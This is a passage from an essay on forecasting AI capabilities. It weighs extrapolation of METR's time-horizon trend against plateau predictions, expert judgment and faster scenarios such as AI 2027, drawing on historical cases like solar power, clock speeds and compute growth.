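### A forecast that mixes three paces

A forecaster can use mechanisms to work out how fast a trend might grow, and something like Lindy's law to judge how likely each pace is. The example below starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and looks two years ahead. In the first branch, METR's doubling time of 131 days continues. In the second, compute growth halves and the horizon's growth halves with it, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies. In the third, the whole industry doubles its pace, as METR found Anthropic had done.

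Within each branch, the standard error is 1.6 doublings. This combines METR's interval for the slope, a factor-of-two error in the starting level, and an assumed random yearly variation of one doubling.

| Forecast for November 2028 | Doubling time | Median horizon | Over a working month (167 hours) | Over a working year (2,000 hours) | Over ten working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 131 days | 1,900 hours | 99% | 48% | 2% |
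| Slowdown | 262 days | 280 hours | 67% | 4% | under 1% |
| Acceleration | 65.5 days | 91,000 hours | over 99% | over 99% | 91% |
| Mixture, trend dated from 2024 | – | 2,000 hours | 91% | 50% | 24% |
| Mixture, trend dated from 2019 | – | 1,900 hours | 95% | 49% | 11% |

If the trend started in 2024, Lindy's law gives continuation 50% of the weight. The rest is split equally between speeding up and slowing down, because the law doesn't indicate which is more likely. If the trend started in 2019, continuation gets 78% and the other two outcomes get 11% each. The example assumes that any change of pace begins immediately, which exaggerates the spread.

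The mixtures and the plain line give nearly the same chance that models will pass a working month or a working year. They give very different chances for ten years, where almost all of the probability comes from the acceleration branch. If a forecaster instead put 40% on a slowdown and 10% on an acceleration, the chance of a ten-year horizon would fall from 24% to 10%, and the chance of a one-year horizon would fall from 50% to 36%.

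Forecasters also need to average the probabilities rather than the horizons. In the first mixture, the weighted average of the three branch medians is about 24,000 hours, or 12 working years, even though the mixture gives only a 50% chance that the horizon exceeds one working year.

New data would change the weights. If continuation starts at 50% and slowdown and acceleration at 25% each, and METR measures a horizon of 280 hours in November 2027, exactly on the line, continuation would rise to about 76% and acceleration would fall to 3%. Slowdown would fall only to 21%, because its median after one year is just 1.4 doublings below the line. Evidence about the causes, such as a drop in the growth of training compute, could change the weight on slowdown before the measured horizons do.

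## How extrapolated lines and their doubters have done

People who extend lines cite the officials who kept expecting solar power to level off, while those who distrust lines cite trends that stopped. Either list is easy to compile once the outcomes are known, so a fair test uses forecasts recorded beforehand, about trends chosen without regard to whether they stayed straight.

A claim that extrapolation works well also needs a stated alternative for comparison. Extending a line can work better than predicting an imminent plateau but worse than asking an expert or predicting that progress will speed up. Writers often cite success against one of these alternatives as if it showed success against all of them.

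### Hindcasts across technologies

The closest thing to a fair test outside AI is a 2013 study by Béla Nagy and colleagues. They collected costs and production volumes for 62 technologies, fitted six formulas to only the early part of each record, and compared the forecasts with what followed. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes the main result. Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, gave the best forecasts, and a straight line in the logarithm of cost against time did nearly as well. The square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly, by about 2.5% per year of forecast horizon. For forecasts far enough ahead, doubling the horizon therefore roughly quadruples the error in the logarithm.

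The two formulas performed alike because production usually grew exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that in the vast majority of cases their forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, though its advantage was perhaps a little larger at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. Critics of AI extrapolation worry about what happens when spending and computing power stop growing exponentially. These hindcasts offer little evidence about that, because they mostly cover periods when production kept growing exponentially.

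These studies also did not compare the line's accuracy with that of human forecasters. Farmer and Lafond used data on 53 technologies to estimate an error range for such lines, but they left out technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen. Sood and colleagues tested performance instead of cost and found that assuming no change for five years worked better than extending an exponential.

### Solar power and birth rates

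Official solar forecasts are the favourite example among people who trust extrapolated lines. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks them second among mistaken predictions that a trend would level off, citing a chart by A.E. Hoekstra. In these forecasts, published in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that new installations would stop rising. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the agency expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016.

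Solar capacity grew by roughly 40% a year in the decade before 2009. The table compares an extension of that rate with the constant growth rate needed to reach the agency's figure for 2030.

| Year | Path to the agency's 2030 figure | 40% a year from 2009 | Actual capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 51 GW | 240 GW | about 300 GW |
| 2023 | 111 GW | 2,600 GW | about 1,400 GW |

After seven years the line was much closer than the official path. After 14 years it was still closer, but it was too high by a factor of 1.8. Growth had slowed from about 44% a year between 2009 and 2016 to about 25% a year between 2016 and 2023. The agency was therefore right that the percentage growth rate would fall, but it expected the fall far too soon, and its figure for 2023 was too low by a factor of about 13. (It describes its figures as scenarios under stated government policies, which excuses part of the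 error.)

Birth rates are a similar case. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* says the United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling at a constant rate. In 2022, for example, the UN expected South Korea's fertility rate to stay just under 0.9 children per woman, but it was 0.72 in 2023, before rising slightly in 2024. The essay acknowledges that South Korea's decline may have ended, but notes that the declines in Colombia and Chile had not.

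These examples do not show that trend lines usually forecast better than demographers. In 1958 the UN forecast a world population of 6.28 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Two years after that forecast, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published their hyperbola, which reached an infinite population in 2026. The UN's accurate 42-year forecast was of a total that depends heavily on people already born, whereas its poor one-year forecast for South Korea depended on how many children people would choose to have.

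### Lines that broke

Growth in processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, looked as dependable as any trend in computing until it slowed sharply after 2004. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, doubling about every two years. At that rate they would have passed 3,000 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest that year reached 6.2 gigahertz.

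The cause was heat. As transistors shrank, engineers could no longer lower the voltage enough to keep faster chips cool. Transistor counts kept growing, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to fit several processors on one chip. A forecaster who extrapolated transistor counts in 2004 would have done well, but one who extrapolated the clock speed of the same chips would have been wrong by a factor of about 500.

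Spain's economy fell below its trend line without reaching any physical limit. It grew by about 3.7% a year in the decade before the financial crisis. Ten more years at that rate would have made it about 44% larger in 2018 than in 2008, but it was only about 4% larger. People now cite Spain and airspeed records, which stopped rising in 1976, because those trends broke, and they cite solar power because its doubters were wrong. Examples chosen for their outcomes don't show how often trends break.

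The most important line to break was AI's own compute trend, which Amodei and Hernandez published for OpenAI in 2018. They had data from inside the industry, a series that had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, and a plausible cause in companies' willingness to pay for larger experiments. They warned against being confident that the doubling every 3.4 months would soon stop, though they did not promise that it would continue.

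The largest training run in their data was for AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind described in October 2017. The next table starts from that run and uses the release dates of two later OpenAI models.

| Model | Months after AlphaGo Zero | Growth in compute at 3.4 months per doubling | Actual growth, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 31 | 550-fold | 2-fold |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 65 | 570,000-fold | 140-fold |

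By the time of GPT-4, the line was about 4,000 times too high. It had failed within three years, a problem that forecasters could have foreseen with simple arithmetic. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5-fold a year. If a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing each year, the cost of the largest run would have risen about eightfold a year. At that rate, if the largest run cost $5 million in 2017, the largest in 2023 would have cost more than $1 trillion.

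Part of the error was in the original slope. AlphaGo Zero was an unusually large run for its time, and it came at the end of a short series, where it had the most influence on the fit. A larger data set that Jaime Sevilla and colleagues assembled in 2022 showed training compute doubling about every six months since 2010. Critics who expected the 3.4-month pace to end were right, but compute kept growing exponentially, and within five years any forecast that large training runs would soon stop growing was too low by a factor of about 100.

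### The line against a predicted plateau

The time-horizon line has a short forecasting record because METR published it only in March 2025. The earlier points, back to GPT-2, show how well the line fits data METR already had. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication. Doubling every seven months would have given 2.4-fold growth, and doubling every four months 4.8-fold.

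By November 2026 the comparison covers 21 months. The table starts from the one-hour horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR published the line. It is based on the assumption that the week-long tasks Faisal reports for November correspond to a 40-hour horizon.

| Assumption made in early 2025 | Horizon in November 2026 | Compared with 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No further progress | 1 hour | 40 times too low |
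| Doubling every seven months | 8 hours | 5 times too low |
| Doubling every five months | 18 hours | 2.2 times too low |
| Doubling every four months | 38 hours | about right |
| Doubling every three months | 128 hours | 3.2 times too high |

All of these exponential forecasts were closer than a forecast of a plateau would have been. But the original forecast, based mainly on the seven-month doubling time, was off by a factor of five, and the one that assumed a four-month doubling time did well only because Kwa and colleagues had already noticed faster growth in a handful of models.

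The original paper's forecast for month-long tasks, late 2028 to early 2031, also looks much too late. A horizon of 167 hours, or one month of work, is about two doublings from 40 hours. Models would reach it in mid-2027 at METR's latest pace, and in early 2028 even at the old seven-month pace. The doubling time would have to lengthen to about 11 months for them to reach it as late as October 2028.

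Some people who doubted the line have since acknowledged their errors. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 LessWrong post, objected that the line had few points and that reasoning models and ordinary language models might belong on separate trends. Its author also thought progress had been slowing for a couple of years and would stall if that continued, but said they would have reason to change their position if METR's results held up. In 2026, the author added "It looks like I was wrong!" to the top of the post.

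The note leaves open one of the post's main arguments, that METR's line, taken at face value, did not imply superintelligence before 2030. The author accepted the projected range for month-long tasks and guessed that important new ideas take people between a month and the length of a PhD. Under those assumptions, the line pointed to human-level AI between mid-2030 and 2040. Faster growth since then has made those dates earlier, but the step from software tasks to new ideas is as uncertain as before.

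Other forecasts of slowing have also done badly so far. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve, but the next models exceeded its ceiling. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, and that forecast has another year to come true.

The programmer Dan Luu has checked the record of a much more prominent sceptic, the writer Ed Zitron. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta a dying company and said that the big technology companies had turned to AI because they no longer knew how to grow. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* reports that Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2024, 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron also thought Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant was so unrealistic that the chief executive should lose his job over it, but Gemini reached 750 million.

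Zitron argued repeatedly in 2024 and 2025 that language models could not improve much further. One reason he gave was that developers could not reduce hallucinations, the false statements models make with apparent confidence. Luu found both the prediction and the reasoning wrong, and had noted in 2024 that programmers could already catch many coding errors by running a model's code and sending it back to the model until the tests passed.

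Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, read the original posts, and removed untestable claims. Luu also left out the prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money, since a company expecting large losses has few other options. This was fairer than counting it as a failure, as a Reddit user had done. A single sceptic chosen for his fame cannot represent everyone who expects a plateau, and many of the scored predictions concern companies' finances rather than what models can do. After one prediction failed, Zitron wrote that attaching dates was not very useful, and by Luu's account he then made fewer dated predictions. A forecast that progress will stop someday can never be proved wrong, so most of the evidence against plateau forecasts comes from the minority of doubters who named a date.

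Over one to two years and about five doublings, extrapolating the line for AI capabilities has been more accurate than predictions of a plateau that gave a date. Nobody has a comparable record for five or ten years.

### The line against expert judgment

Supporters of extrapolation often cite how much forecasters underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at UC Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest that included MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school competitions. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% that month.

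Extending a line did no better. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who created the benchmark, extrapolated a log-linear trend between accuracy and model size and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to reach 40%. Minerva passed 40% with 540 billion, or about 10¹². It had trained on mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning, and chose its answers by a vote among many attempts. The horizontal axis showed only model size, so it captured none of these changes. This may be the largest error of any published extrapolation in AI, and it predicted too little progress.

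Experts also underestimated AI's progress at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects AI to progress smoothly, had put the chance at 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects sudden jumps, had put it at 16% or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result counts against the experts, but it doesn't support extrapolation because there was no established trend line for olympiad medals.

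More recent forecasts have been more accurate. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Most were early in their careers, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median predictions with the results.

| Measure | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
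| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

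By the time many people answered, OpenAI's o3 had raised the starting scores to about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, and very slightly on RE-Bench. The median forecasts were almost exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, seven points too high for SWE-bench Verified, and nearly 13 points too low for OSWorld. Measured in odds, the SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld forecasts were each off by a factor of about 1.7, and the Cybench forecast was off by a factor of 2.8.

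The reasons people gave for their forecasts suggest when extending a trend helps. Epoch AI thinks many got Cybench wrong because they focused on its difficulty instead of extending the existing trend. Some expected the SWE-bench Verified score to rise quickly toward its ceiling because they thought it had reached the steep part of an S-curve, but it rose more slowly. For revenue, many did extend a trend of two- to threefold growth a year, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Even from a corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion, threefold growth would give only $19.2 billion.

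The same people were less accurate about wider effects. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later, so accuracy over one year gives little reason to prefer either group's view of the next ten years.

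The State of AI Report has published a longer series of predictions. It makes about ten each year and grades them the following year.

| Reports | Hits | Partly right | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 31 | 8 | 20 |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

These forecasts were recorded in advance, as required, but the authors grade their own predictions and don't compare the results with those of an extrapolated line. A 53% hit rate up to 2024 may also be better than it sounds, since many of the predictions were about unlikely events.

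Experts rarely make forecasts that can be compared directly with an extrapolated line. Cotra, who finished third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, made one in January 2026. The long-run line gave a figure of just under 20 hours for the end of the year, and she raised it to a median of 24. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 made her forecast seem out of date. Its horizon was only half her median, but it came out very early in the year and had at least one success on 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours.

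The November result of about 40 hours exceeded the January median and equals Cotra's 80th percentile. Expert judgment was therefore slightly closer than the long-run line, but extending METR's faster trend since 2023 would have been closer than either. So the choice of start date mattered more than whether an expert adjusted the result, and one year of evidence does not clearly favour lines or experts.

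### The line against faster forecasts

In March 2026, Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. At METR's latest pace, a horizon of 40 hours on 20 November would grow to about 52 hours by 31 December. Cotra's January median would then be too low by a factor of 2.2, and the March guess too high by a factor of about 1.9. Errors of that size are close to METR's uncertainty, so neither forecast clearly failed, but the March guess was not clearly better than the January median.

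Cotra had also pointed out that agents could already complete much longer projects, such as building a C compiler, when people specified them precisely. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a related error. Its author had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but by 2026 put the ratio at around 20 and considered well over 100 plausible. So a forecast of 100 hours can be too high for METR's tasks and far too low for tasks that are easy and cheap to check.

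An earlier forecast of sudden acceleration failed more clearly. Greenblatt had considered an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025, about three and a half times what GPT-5 achieved that month. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February. Greenblatt had expected the jump to come from much larger reinforcement learning runs. Companies did scale up reinforcement learning, but that year's progress included no very large jumps.

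*AI 2027* gives the most detailed test of this kind because its scenario includes numerical predictions. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later clarified in *AI 2027* that 2027 was their single most likely year for superhuman AI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

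| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| 80% time horizon, against the model's central path | – | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| 80% time horizon, against the graph published in error | – | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

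The benchmark prediction was the worst of these. The score started at 72%, had made only about a fifth of the predicted gain by the middle of the year, and was still below 85% in December.

The 65% depends on how the graders combined their grades. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The 65% also includes a score of only 17% for one category, AI's effect on the speed of software research. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this score was low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how large the effect was at the start, not because it had since grown slowly. By the summer of 2026 the group put overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, but it had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark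 predictions from the comparison.

The good result for time horizons may not last. The central path that scored 1.04 reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. By the rough estimate used earlier for Naam's comparison, the best models' 80% horizon in November was 3 to 8 hours. At METR's latest pace, that horizon would take another 14 to 19 months to reach 120 hours. The path's superexponential curve was hard to distinguish from an exponential early in the year, but by the end of the year it appears to be far too high.

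In 2022, Luu reviewed predictions by several well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found that most were wrong. Kurzweil is often credited with 86% accuracy, but when Luu checked the same predictions, 7% were accurate. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil predicted that people would have unlimited lifespans by 2011. Luu compares him to Zitron because both make new predictions after their old ones fail, though Kurzweil expects enormous progress and Zitron expects none. The trend in Kurzweil's chart of computing speed continued much as expected, but that did not make his forecasts about medicine or everyday life accurate.

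On this evidence, forecasts of progress well above the recent trend have usually been too early, at horizons from a few months to a decade, but they have sometimes been more accurate than the long-run line. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. They shortened their estimates of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, shorter than both.

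The group has since become more confident in an early date. In November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now think AI that can replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress, had given even odds of that happening before 2029.
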